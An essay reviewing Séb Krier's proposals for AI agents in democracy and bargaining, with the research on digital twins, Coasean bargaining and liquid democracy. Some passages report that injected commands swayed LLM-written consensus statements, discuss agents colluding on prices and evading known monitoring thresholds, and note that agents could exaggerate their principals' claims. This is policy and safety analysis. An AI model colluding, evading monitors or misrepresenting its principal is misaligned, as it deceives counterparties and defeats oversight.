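# Séb Krier on AI for democracy, institutions and collective deliberation

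## Krier's background and the 2025 paper on AGI and free societies

Séb Krier is a lawyer and policy specialist who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind, where he leads policy development and strategy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's biography, *Séb Krier*, lists a law degree from King's College London and a master's degree from University College London. It also lists his time as head of regulation at the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, where he led a review of AI across the public sector and designed policy on the oversight of automated decisions. He also writes about what AI could do for democratic government, in a personal capacity and not on behalf of Google DeepMind. He argues broadly that advanced AI can help citizens state their preferences, bargain, deliberate and hold officials to account.

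A few terms recur in it. AGI means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks. An AI agent carries out tasks and takes actions for someone, called its principal, with limited supervision. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the people affected by a decision, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. These costs are one reason governments exist. A million residents can't negotiate the route of a road, so they elect someone to decide it.

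The argument starts with *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, March 2025), which examines how AGI would affect the balance of power that keeps a society free. Krier wrote it with Justin Bullock of Texas A&M University and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and its claims belong to all three. They define AGI as AI that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks. In places they also assume that AI handles every decision at least as well as a person, and some of their boldest conclusions about government depend on this stronger assumption.

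### The narrow corridor

The framework comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the power of the state and the power of society roughly balance. They call a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an absent Leviathan, and one strong enough to crush the people it governs a despotic Leviathan. Few societies have entered the corridor and stayed there. The state and society both keep trying to expand their power, and new technology can tip the balance without anyone choosing it. Bullock and colleagues give the example of industrialisation, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and which democracies survived by adding social security and formal collective bargaining.

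AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Much depends on what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility, the degree to which a state can see and measure the society it governs. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they keep birth registers and require financial reporting. With AGI, a government could use software to watch every CCTV feed continuously, whereas today an officer reviews the footage after someone reports a crime. But citizens, companies and criminals would get similar tools, which they could use to build financial structures and synthetic identities that defeat ordinary analysis. The traffic of billions of agents would hide much more. Krier and his co-authors expect an arms race and see an early version of it in payments. Electronic money has made economic life easier to monitor in countries like India, while cryptocurrencies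 have opened new routes for money laundering.

A despotic state becomes more likely if governments adopt AGI without restraint, and an absent state becomes more likely if everyone else adopts it before governments do. In a summary for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock compared liberal democracies to a tightrope walker with a hurricane approaching.

Cheap monitoring also carries a less obvious danger, which Bullock and colleagues call perfect enforcement. Their example is Tesla's 2022 recall of its Full Self-Driving software, which the American road-safety regulator required because the software made rolling stops at junctions. By their account, it had learned this from human drivers, who do the same at empty junctions. Drivers usually get away with it because the law lets traffic officers judge which cases matter. When software drives, the regulator can see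 every rolling stop and insist on a strictness that would seem draconian if applied to people. Many laws are tolerable only because they are not strictly enforced, so a state that becomes able to enforce them strictly gains power without passing new ones. Bullock and colleagues also see a benefit, since automated enforcement would expose badly drafted rules and press legislators to fix them. But that requires legislators to move faster than enforcement does, and the paper gives no particular reason to expect this.

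Krier and his co-authors cite Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, as a system that governs at scale and still earns trust. Users attach corrections or context to a post, and a note appears only if enough other users find it valuable. The algorithm gives extra weight to notes with supporters from different ends of the political spectrum, which makes it harder for one camp to push a note through alone. Anyone can inspect the code, and they credit this openness with a high degree of trust, though they cite no measurement of it. A note also settles a fairly small matter, whether a post needs context. Rewarding agreement across camps is harder in disputes over taxes or borders, where the camps want different things and someone has to lose.

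### Officials and agencies

Bullock and colleagues examine AGI's effects on government at three levels: officials' individual decisions, the structure of their agencies, and the democratic input that sets those agencies' goals.

American federal agencies had already listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in an inventory begun in 2023. Most of these uses generate or simplify data, or support a human's choice. AGI would also take over the judgement in individual decisions. For instance, an agent could do a policy analyst's work by sending one sub-agent to read the licensing rules, another to check the case law and a third to contact outsiders for data. A human would then approve or reject the result.

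The paper's best case for automation concerns tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for rule-following software to process. The burden falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system might plausibly repair the damage done by this crude automation, because it could weigh context before opening an audit and could also handle the complicated returns of the rich. However, nobody can punish an AI system, and if many agencies use the same underlying model, a single flaw affects all of them at once.

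The paper describes two possible designs for government agencies. In one, AI agents fill the separate offices of the classic bureaucracy described by the sociologist Max Weber, with its hierarchy and formal records. In the other, one vast system replaces the offices and copies itself whenever the work grows. The second design could be faster, but it could also centralise control in very few hands, which the paper ranks among the gravest dangers. Orders that once needed the cooperation of thousands of officials would need hardly any, so few people would be in a position to refuse them.

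Krier and his co-authors list several possible gains at this level, including personal agents that argue each citizen's case directly. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that agents could make Coasean bargaining cheap. In this kind of bargaining, those who cause a harm and those who bear it settle the matter privately. Krier took the idea much further six months later.

### Citizens' voice and digital twins

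Elections set a government's broad goals, and public consultations are supposed to fill in the detail, but both convey little of what citizens think. One member of parliament represents tens of thousands of people with different views, and civil servants could not get through a million replies to a consultation. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could run deliberations that properly consider contributions from millions of citizens.

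Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can already summarise text in bulk. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, grant that this could help, since overworked officials also lose and distort information. But they caution that summarising means selecting some views and merging others, and that in the extreme case, turning many opinions into one summary is a way of deciding.

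A more radical proposal is the digital twin, an AI model of one citizen, built to predict or express that citizen's political preferences. Bullock and colleagues argue that if a twin represented someone's interests accurately in 99% of cases, it would seem reasonable to let it stand in whenever that person lacked the time or knowledge to take part. Elected representatives might then oversee the AI system more than they speak for voters. AGI could also set the agenda by drafting proposals, ranking them, and collecting reactions from twins and from people as needed. In Community Notes, by contrast, users write the notes and the algorithm only sorts them. If the same system writes the options and then polls its own models of the public, a citizen who wants something that isn't on the list has no obvious way to propose it.

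In early 2025, Krier and his co-authors could draw on two studies. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from a list of 67. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the choices of the other half from short profiles with details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

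In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a cruder rule which assumes that left-wingers always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. They were also 65 to 77% accurate on choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict.

The method was more useful for estimating the group's preferences than an individual's. Gudiño and colleagues scored each proposal by the share of its pairings that it won, then tested how well a small sample could reproduce the scores from all 267 people. A 5% sample alone accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in scores. Adding a model's predictions for some of the missing people raised this to about 75%. But all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates, and some answers flipped when the two options were swapped. The researchers concluded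 that LLMs were not ready for full deployment. In the headline test, each twin was also based only on a person's age, schooling and politics, so people with the same profile got the same predicted vote.

In the revised version of *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters across 363 elections. They used data from the American national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 and from a participatory budget in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents vote on which local projects to fund. The simulated choices matched the real ones 84.5% of the time in the two-way American contests. In Aarau, where voters had many projects to compare, agreement fell to 28% in a survey before the vote and to 5.7% in the vote itself.

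In Aarau, simulated voters matched real ones much better collectively than individually, depending on how the votes were counted. The common method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Under "equal shares", each voter controls an equal slice of the budget, which can go only to projects that voter supported. With equal shares and a similar proportional rule, simulated and real voters produced outcomes that were on average 69.9% consistent, well above the figure for the common method.

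Bullock and colleagues attribute this benefit to simple ballots, such as a race between two presidential candidates, but it applies to the budgeting votes, since the American simulations used ordinary majority counting. Majumdar and colleagues' explanation also makes the benefit less impressive. Equal shares favours cheap projects that need little support, so many of the same projects win whoever votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same even with 80% of the voters absent. If the result changes that little when most voters are missing, it is unsurprising that it changes little when software imitates them badly. Pournaras still defends the conclusion in a chapter of *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues that fairer voting methods reduce the biases of AI voting assistance.

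Later researchers built twins from much more data, with disappointing results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave each twin its human's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins, covering subjects from politics to luxury shopping. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged 0.20. On a measure of closeness where random answers scored 0.629, the full twins scored 0.748 and models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra data did help somewhat in telling people apart, since the demographic models' correlation was only 0.145. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes the same problem in personality testing, where a model can achieve a low average error by giving everybody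 roughly the typical answer.

The 99% threshold is also out of a twin's reach on some kinds of questions, because the person it represents doesn't answer them that consistently. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study, on the same pool of participants, in which twins reached 72% accuracy. That was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own previous answers, so people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. The study used survey questions and psychology experiments, and voters may well be more consistent on policies they care about.

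Better models may narrow part of the gap, and advising voters is easier than voting on their behalf. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views and priorities of 6,022 German voters and asked it to recommend a party to each. Its advice matched an expert model's for just under 70% of them, and in just over 10% of cases it risked steering the voter to a party that was a poor fit. The researchers thought the apparent biases were serious enough to concern developers. Voters can still ignore bad advice, but they may never find out that a proxy has voted badly for them.

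### The worries and the remedies

Bullock and colleagues worry about alignment (whether the system does what people want), accuracy, and human dignity when AGI is used in democratic input. They warn that an unaligned system in the middle of the democratic process would be open to manipulation and would distort the input government receives.

Gudiño later measured one version of this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), published under his full surname, Gudiño-Rosero. He had language models write consensus statements from the opinions of participants in a British deliberation experiment, and added one hostile contribution to each set of opinions. With a small open model and no defences, the statement's stance changed in 57.9% of cases. Evenly divided questions were the most vulnerable, and direct commands to the model worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics.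 A layered defence cut the rate to 20.2%, but it also altered about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

The 2025 paper also briefly warns that malicious actors could use AGI to coordinate large numbers of unwitting people towards a harmful end, such as an AI-assisted coup. It suggests that society may have to limit access to such powers of coordination, much as it controls dangerous biotechnology, but doesn't work out who would control access. This is an awkward gap, because the people best placed to attempt a coup are often already inside the state that would license access.

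Their main remedies are privacy technology, human oversight and experiments that begin with small local trials. The privacy tools include personal data vaults and systems that analyse encrypted data without exposing it. These tools address the fear of a despotic state fairly directly but do little about an absent one, because encryption protects money launderers as well as dissidents. They therefore also want legal ways to override privacy in defined circumstances. Privacy also conflicts with accuracy, because a faithful digital twin needs a great deal of personal information. Gudiño-Rosero warns that a government that turned authoritarian could use such records to monitor or control the people they were meant to represent. He proposes that citizens control their own models and data, or that developers model only elected representatives, using public records.

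Human oversight makes sense inside an agency, where a trained official has the time and the duty to check what the software recommends. A citizen who has a twin must do this checking themselves, though they have the twin because they are short of time. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public platform on which AI agents interview their users and then deliberate for them. Users could correct anything their agent wrote, and a weekly email prompted them to look. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content, but the agents may not have portrayed users carefully. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

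Local experiments are best suited to testing accuracy. A town could run twins alongside an ordinary vote, count how often they disagree with the actual votes, and see whether the errors are more common for conservatives or people without degrees, as the Brazilian results suggest they might be. Such a trial would reveal much less about manipulation, since few attackers would use their best methods on a local vote with so little at stake.

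None of these measures addresses the worry about dignity. Bullock and colleagues ask whether people who delegate their democratic input to a proxy also give up the chance to take part in a common endeavour. Lazar and Manuali argue that some parts of the democratic process have value in themselves and that nobody should automate them. They would keep LLMs out of formal decisions and use them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly argues that AI should help citizens express and understand views but never speak for them. Gudiño-Rosero raises a practical concern about political deskilling, in which people who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting for.

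The disagreement comes from different views of what voting is for. For someone who sees it as a way to get preferences into policy, an accurate twin has no drawback and gives busy people a voice they now lack. Someone who thinks that working out a view alongside other citizens is part of voting's purpose would consider a very good twin worse than a poor one, because fewer people would feel the need to overrule it. Bullock and colleagues leave their question open, and the same paper lists digital twins among the tools that could revive democratic engagement.

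## The September 2025 proposal for personal agents that bargain

Krier returned to how AI could make bargaining easier in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (September 2025), an essay for the Cosmos Institute. He starts from externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people who had no say in the action that caused them. Examples include a truck's diesel fumes and the noise of a neighbour's leaf blower. Governments usually respond with one rule for everyone, such as a ban. Krier blames many of these rules on transaction costs, which he thinks AI agents could greatly reduce.

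### Coase, Hayek and Ostrom

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle externalities privately if bargaining were cheap. Suppose a factory's smoke does $500 of damage a year to a neighbour, and a filter would cost $300 a year. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter because it is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour pays it between $300 and $500 a year to install one. The filter is installed in both cases, and the legal right affects only who pays for it.

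With a million neighbours, the transaction costs would far exceed the price of the filter. Coase knew this, and David Friedman concluded in *Postscript to Coase*, after rereading him, that Coase's famous article criticised economists for assuming transaction costs away. Krier also treats free bargaining as a theoretical benchmark, but thinks agents could bring the world much closer to it.

Krier takes from Friedrich Hayek the point that planners lack local knowledge. An official who closes a street to trucks can't know that one household has a child with asthma and another is out all day. Prices can reflect some of this knowledge, because people act on what they know when they buy and sell. His third source is Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that successfully managed their own fisheries and forests. Her work fits his plan less well, because those communities relied mainly on shared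 rules about who could take what, while he wants agents to work largely through prices.

### The delivery truck

In Krier's scheme, everyone has an advocate agent, a personal AI that represents their interests in negotiations or public decisions. The agent learns that person's preferences from conversation and experience, for example that they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, or would share a car if the detour took less than ten minutes. It then bargains with millions of other agents based on those preferences.

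His main example is a delivery truck planning its route. A resident's agent takes her child's asthma into account and posts a high price for letting a diesel truck into the street, and the neighbours' agents post prices of their own. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of going another way, and either pays this "clean air fee" or reroutes. If 30 households ask for 10 cents each, for instance, the fee is $3, so the truck will reroute if the detour costs $2 and pay if it costs $5. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to zero. An automated escrow account could hold the payment until the trip is complete, with the courts as a last resort.

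A ban would stop both trucks, while no rule would let both through for free. Krier gives the example of his old London neighbourhood, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants by closing its roads to cars at certain times. Under his system, taxis could pay to cut through.

But a truck that avoids one street usually drives down another. The people there get the fumes, and the truck has to pay them only if they have agents too. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) raise a similar problem with the agent markets they propose, which count only the preferences of people who take part. They say that people who lack an agent or don't want one would need additional protection.

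Krier borrows from Tomašev and colleagues the idea of a new economic layer in which agents trade faster than people can supervise. In one of their examples, two agents want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for a special agent currency, which it later spends on something its user cares about more. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest partly sealing agent markets off from the ordinary economy, and a separate currency is one way to do that. Krier's version would be hard to seal off, because his truck affects real streets and its fee compensates the residents.

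The resident's agent also has to estimate what cleaner air is worth to her, and she may never have thought about it. A post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem argues that people often discover their preferences by seeing results, so they can't fully instruct an agent in advance. The digital twins discussed earlier often predicted individual answers poorly, and an agent that sets prices has to make the same kind of prediction. A mistake over a 10-cent fee does little harm and the resident can correct it the next day, but selling the right to object to a building is much harder to undo.

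### The homeowners' bargaining club

In Krier's second case, a developer wants to put an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. Today the outcome depends on who has more influence over the planning authority. Under Krier's proposal, the developer's agent must find a price that every homeowner will accept, and the project goes ahead only if the site is worth that much to the developer. Since every homeowner has to agree, any one of them can hold out for an absurd sum.

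Krier's answer is a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says honesty is then the best strategy, because overstating their minimum could prevent a deal and wouldn't increase an owner's payment, since everyone receives a "common clearing price". His claim depends on how the software sets that price, which he doesn't explain.

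Suppose three owners would accept minimums of $40,000, $60,000 and $90,000, and the developer will pay up to $300,000 in all. The deal is worthwhile because the owners need only $190,000 between them. One possible rule pays every owner the highest minimum that any of them states. If all three are honest, each receives $90,000 and the developer pays $270,000. But if the third owner says $100,000, the developer pays exactly $300,000, the deal still goes through, and he receives $10,000 more. He therefore has a reason to overstate his minimum, though doing so is risky because he may not know the developer's limit.

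Another rule fixes the price at $80,000 per owner. Nobody can change the price by lying, so honesty is best. But the third owner refuses, and a worthwhile deal fails. An offer of $95,000 each would have satisfied everyone and cost the developer $285,000, but whoever sets the price in advance doesn't know that.

Another rule rewards honesty and never blocks a worthwhile deal. It pays each owner the most they could have claimed without preventing the deal, given what the others claimed. The three owners would receive $150,000, $170,000 and $200,000, a total of $520,000. The developer will pay only $300,000, so someone else would have to contribute the remaining $220,000.

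Better software can't solve this problem in general. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure secures every worthwhile trade without outside money. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved that when a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's consent, the chance that a worthwhile project is approved falls towards zero as the group grows, under mild conditions. They also give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows the project is worthwhile.

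Roughly, this is because one person's exaggeration matters less in a larger group. An owner who adds $10,000 to a claim in a club of three risks losing the sale. In a club of 1,000, each owner can expect the same exaggeration to make almost no difference, so they all exaggerate and the total rises above what the developer will pay.

Agents make it easier to send and compare offers, but owners still gain by hiding what they would accept. Krier suggests protecting owners' privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that an owner's figure meets the club's rules, but not that it is the lowest the owner would accept.

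Krier's airline example has the same difficulty. He says airlines make few allowances for allergies because they can't tell life-threatening ones from mild ones, and he expects agents to accurately convey how strong each passenger's need is. But a passenger with a mild allergy would benefit from an agent that exaggerates it. A medical record could show how severe the allergy is, but there is no similar record of how much a homeowner likes the view.

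The truck case is easier because the truck can take another route, so residents who ask too much lose the fee. A developer who has bought a plot, by contrast, can't move it.

### Two remedies for holdouts

Krier proposes two remedies for owners who name absurd prices. The first is a tax on the price an owner claims, an idea that goes back to the economist Arnold Harberger. Someone who demands $10 million to accept the building would regularly pay a percentage of that amount, such as $100,000 a year at a 1% rate.

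A tax like this would discourage wild claims, but it makes honesty the best choice only at the right rate. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance each year that a developer will accept an owner's honest price. With a 1% tax, adding a dollar to the claim brings in about five cents a year on average and costs one cent, so some exaggeration still pays. At 10%, the owner would do better to claim too little. The right rate depends on the chance of a sale, which varies from house to house. Honest people are also taxed, since a resident who really would need a large sum to give up her view must pay every year for claiming it.

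The second remedy, which Krier considers more important, is compensation from those who block a project. When a neighbourhood refuses new homes, renters and commuters scattered across the city lose out, but they rarely organise. Their agents could add up their losses, and any group that vetoed the project would have to reimburse them. The agents could also bargain directly with the holdouts. But renters would then have the same reason to inflate their losses as homeowners have to inflate their prices.

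Both remedies charge people for refusing. This could let some deals go through that would otherwise fail, because the theorems assume that anyone can refuse for free. It also makes the system less voluntary than Krier suggests. A homeowner who must pay to say no has lost part of the right that the developer was supposed to buy, and some public authority has to set and collect the charge.

### Costs, friction and collusion

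Krier grants that agents have costs, including computing, privacy protection and set-up, but argues that a negotiation that takes $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. He was more cautious in a 2026 podcast interview with the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, where he called cheap negotiation at scale "a big assumption".

Fradkin had already examined that assumption with four other economists in *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak, Manning and colleagues, 2025). They expect agents to reduce the costs of searching and contracting, but also to make prices harder to compare and to cause congestion, since people will make many more attempts to bargain if each one takes almost no effort. A reader commenting on the essay on the Cosmos Institute site wrote that companies may not find it worthwhile to haggle with individual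 customers, even if they lose a few to competitors.

Krier partly concedes this. He writes that constant renegotiation would take a lot of resources even for AGI, so agents would probably settle on stable terms for most issues. Those terms would be a lot like the noise ordinances he wants to improve on, though agents could presumably revise them faster than a council does.

Another reader objected that some friction is useful. AI can now tailor a job application in seconds, so a tailored application no longer shows that the applicant wants the job. The same could happen in local politics. A resident who spends an evening at a planning meeting shows that the issue matters to her, but an agent could object to every project in the city. Krier's essay has no direct answer, though posting a price replaces some of the lost signal if the owner has to pay tax on that price.

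Krier later wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) with four other Google DeepMind researchers. Their main concern is that AGI might first appear as a network of specialised agents, with no single system that developers could test. One of their many suggestions is a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trading, to discourage spam and brute-force haggling. They acknowledge that the tax would have downsides. One is that it would give up some of the savings on which Krier's scheme depends.

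The paper also deals with collusion, which agents would make easier along with every other kind of coordination. In his essay, Krier welcomes the idea that 10,000 residents' agents could form a coalition in a nanosecond and name one price for accepting a factory's pollution. Delivery companies could use the same tools to agree never to pay more than a cent to enter any street.

Tomašev and colleagues propose tying every agent to a verified legal owner and searching transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as money moving in circles or supposedly independent agents fixing prices. Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The monitoring triggers would stay secret, because capable agents would learn to stay just below any known threshold. The paper also recommends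 preventing any agent, owner or group from gaining too much power or computing capacity.

These measures are best suited to catching agents that conspire openly and leave records. But pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing this and call for safeguards, but don't specify any that would detect this kind of collusion. They also say that many of their measures still need development.

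Detecting coordinated pricing with software wouldn't settle which coalitions to allow. The homeowners' club, too, is a group of sellers who agree on one price. Krier would presumably permit it but forbid the delivery companies from doing the same, and I can see the appeal of that.

 But a legislature or a court would have to draw that line, as competition law does now for companies and trade unions.

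### Small trials and public money

In the 2026 interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Krier described a modest way to begin. A town could keep its 11 pm noise curfew but let residents bargain around it. Before 11, a resident who wants quiet would pay the neighbour to stop the party, and after 11 the neighbour would pay the resident to let it continue. The curfew would remain as a simple rule for anyone who doesn't want to bargain.

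Krier expects agents to be good at managing calendars within a couple of years, but thinks bargaining over noise will take longer because local councils would have to adopt the system and residents would have to accept it. He noted that Estonia has automated much of its government efficiently, but its neighbours haven't rushed to copy it. He said that people shouldn't bargain over everything, and that habits such as being a good neighbour are worth keeping.

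Krier mentioned one early trial, Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded household items on behalf of some of the company's employees. He said everyone was happy with the results, though people with more capable models got better deals. Fradkin pointed out that the employees were selling things they no longer needed, so they might have been pleased just to get rid of them. Almost any price leaves such a seller better off, so the trial was a much easier test than bargaining for the homeowner who needs $90,000.

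The idea has also attracted public money in Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £49.8 million on a programme to help agents deal with each other securely, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026). The programme's thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), takes the delivery truck example from Krier's essay and credits him. It notes that nobody today would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution. Krier had thanked Alex Obadia, who wrote the thesis, for comments on the essay, so the two didn't reach the idea independently.

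ARIA leaves it to the AI industry to make agents more capable and better aligned with their users. Its own programme focuses on cryptography and secure hardware that would let agents make commitments others can verify. This could reduce the cost of enforcing deals, and it responds to the fear of another reader of Krier's essay that powerful agents would cheat the payment system. ARIA plans to open a physical arena in early 2027 where agents will run businesses in a small economy, with rewards for teams that find ways to attack them.

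Secure commitments won't stop homeowners from overstating their price, which is a game theory problem. The February 2026 version of the thesis removed "AI Game Theory" as a core research pillar. However, ARIA has also funded a short project on whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own bargaining rules. Samuele Marro describes the project in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*.

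## Agents that speak for citizens in politics, and the limits Krier sets

Before neighbours can bargain over a noisy party, somebody has to decide whether the host has a right to make noise or the neighbours have a right to quiet. In the factory example, the starting right affected only who paid for the filter, because the neighbour was assumed to have enough money to buy one. If she has only $200 to spare and the factory has the right to pollute, she can't buy the $300 filter, even though the smoke does her $500 of damage a year. If she has the right to clean air, the factory buys the filter.

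Krier accepts that wealth matters in this way, and gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash and so accepts a low price from a factory for the right to pollute. People also tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, which economists call the endowment effect. As a result, they often keep the rights they start with even when bargaining is easy. Krier therefore considers the choice of starting rights a constitutional one. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave any changes to democratic politics.

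Existing law doesn't settle every case. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Benzell asked who has the right when a colleague never showers. Krier, who admitted to a classical liberal bias, sided with the colleague, arguing that a smell does no harm. Fradkin said it definitely harmed him. They were joking, but the three of them couldn't agree on where bargaining should start, even though all were sympathetic to the idea.

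Ammann's *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* builds on Krier's essay and suggests that unequal starting points may be acceptable if everyone gets richer fast enough. If Alice has two units of wealth, Bob has one, and both double their wealth every year, Bob is always one year behind. This is reassuring for things Bob can buy as soon as he has the money, such as better medicine, but when he and Alice bid for the same quiet street, she can always offer twice as much.

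### Equal votes and agent vouchers

Krier thinks today's democratic institutions are too slow and too easily captured to set these rights well, but he thinks agents can improve them. He proposes a second mode of negotiation in which everyone's vote has equal weight, whatever their wealth. He would use it for community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, and leave commercial matters such as delivery routes to prices.

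Krier expects agents to switch easily between the two modes, but the choice of mode can decide who wins. A rich developer might be able to buy every homeowner's consent and still lose a vote. His example of the ugly building is about neighbourhood character, yet he settles it by price. Agents can't be left to choose the mode, since each would favour the one that suits its principal.

The essay also doesn't explain how people would negotiate with equal votes. If 16 households slightly prefer a new building and 14 would hate it, a simple vote approves it. Prices would reflect how strongly people feel, but they would also favour the rich. Agents could perhaps trade votes across issues, giving way on the building in return for support on a bus route, but Krier doesn't develop this.

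Krier suggests that governments or charities pay for a basic agent so that poorer citizens don't go without one, much as governments pay for public defenders. One model is Sweden's school vouchers, which give families public money to spend at the school they choose. Agent vouchers would be generous for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, but wouldn't cover disputes over parking or lawn ornaments. Krier worries that a list of approved uses would bring back central planning, so he also considers giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power to use as they like. He thinks a mixture of the two might work best.

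He expects the cost to fall, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. However, bargaining agents compete with each other, unlike phones, and one that is slightly worse than its opponent may lose money in every deal. Vouchers also equalise only the agents, so the poor farmer could have an excellent one and still need to sell.

### Delegating by topic

In Krier's political scheme, each citizen's agent would learn their values, deliberate about policy on their behalf, and look for compromises with millions of other agents. The agent would also take part in a continuous liquid democracy, where people vote themselves or delegate their vote by topic, and can take it back at any time. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) adds that delegates can pass on the votes they receive. For instance, a citizen could vote on schools herself and give her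 vote on hospitals to a nurse she trusts, who might pass it to a health economist.

Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes a simpler system in which every citizen has one AI delegate that votes on each bill according to that citizen's preferences. Under both proposals, people would no longer have to choose between whole party programmes. Gudiño-Rosero notes that parties offer policies in bundles, and no bundle is guaranteed to suit a particular voter.

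The research on liquid democracy is mixed. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reviews experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than they would have under ordinary majority voting. To see how this can happen, suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of choosing the better of two policies and err independently. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time, but if they all delegate to one expert who is right 80% of the time, the group will be right only 80% of the time.

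The same review also covers more favourable theoretical work, in which liquid democracy usually does well when people delegate in realistic ways, such as to someone more competent. But the review warns that one capable AI agent could collect votes from a great many users. Even if votes were spread across many agents, those built on the same few models would tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of their votes could contain much less independent judgement than a million human votes.

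### How well an agent can know its principal

Krier is optimistic that agents can learn people's values from little data. He cites *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method that he says can turn a handful of preferences into readable principles that accurately reconstruct the values of individuals and groups. The method starts with pairs of texts, mostly chatbot answers, and records of which text in each pair people preferred. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as a preference for politeness. Software then merges near-duplicates and keeps the principles that best reproduce the choices. Another model can use the resulting list, called a constitution, to predict new choices.

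In one test, the researchers reversed people's choices so that the model's default preferences would lead to wrong answers. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution, and 66% of a new set with a constitution drawn from 65 examples. Random guessing would match 50%.

The test on individuals was much weaker. It covered only two people, who had made 9 and 12 choices. It also scored each constitution on the same choices used to write it. Each person's constitution described their own choices better than the other person's, but the test couldn't show whether it would predict new ones. The choices were also between chatbot answers, so they reveal little about someone's views on taxes or housing.

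Findeis and colleagues also warn that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well. If a resident has opposed three tall buildings, her choices may not show whether she dislikes the height, the extra traffic or the developer. Each explanation could imply a different vote on the next project. A list of principles at least lets her read and correct what the agent has inferred.

Agents that gather more information can do better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an earlier study that built digital twins from interviews. The twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey, where 1 means matching people's answers as well as those people match their own when asked again. Adding survey data raised the score to 0.86, while models with only demographic facts scored 0.74. The twins scored only 0.66 on economic games, which are closer to the bargaining Krier has in mind. Peng and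 colleagues caution that the study's data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

In Peng and colleagues' own larger study, the twins were poor at estimating both individual answers and the whole group's average, which matters if agents are to cast equal votes. Peng and colleagues calculated that the twins' estimate of the average was about as accurate as asking ten people. The models in the Brazilian experiment did improve estimates of group opinion, but they had trained on other participants' choices between the same kinds of policy. A political agent may therefore need to keep asking people about politics rather than infer their views from the rest of their lives.

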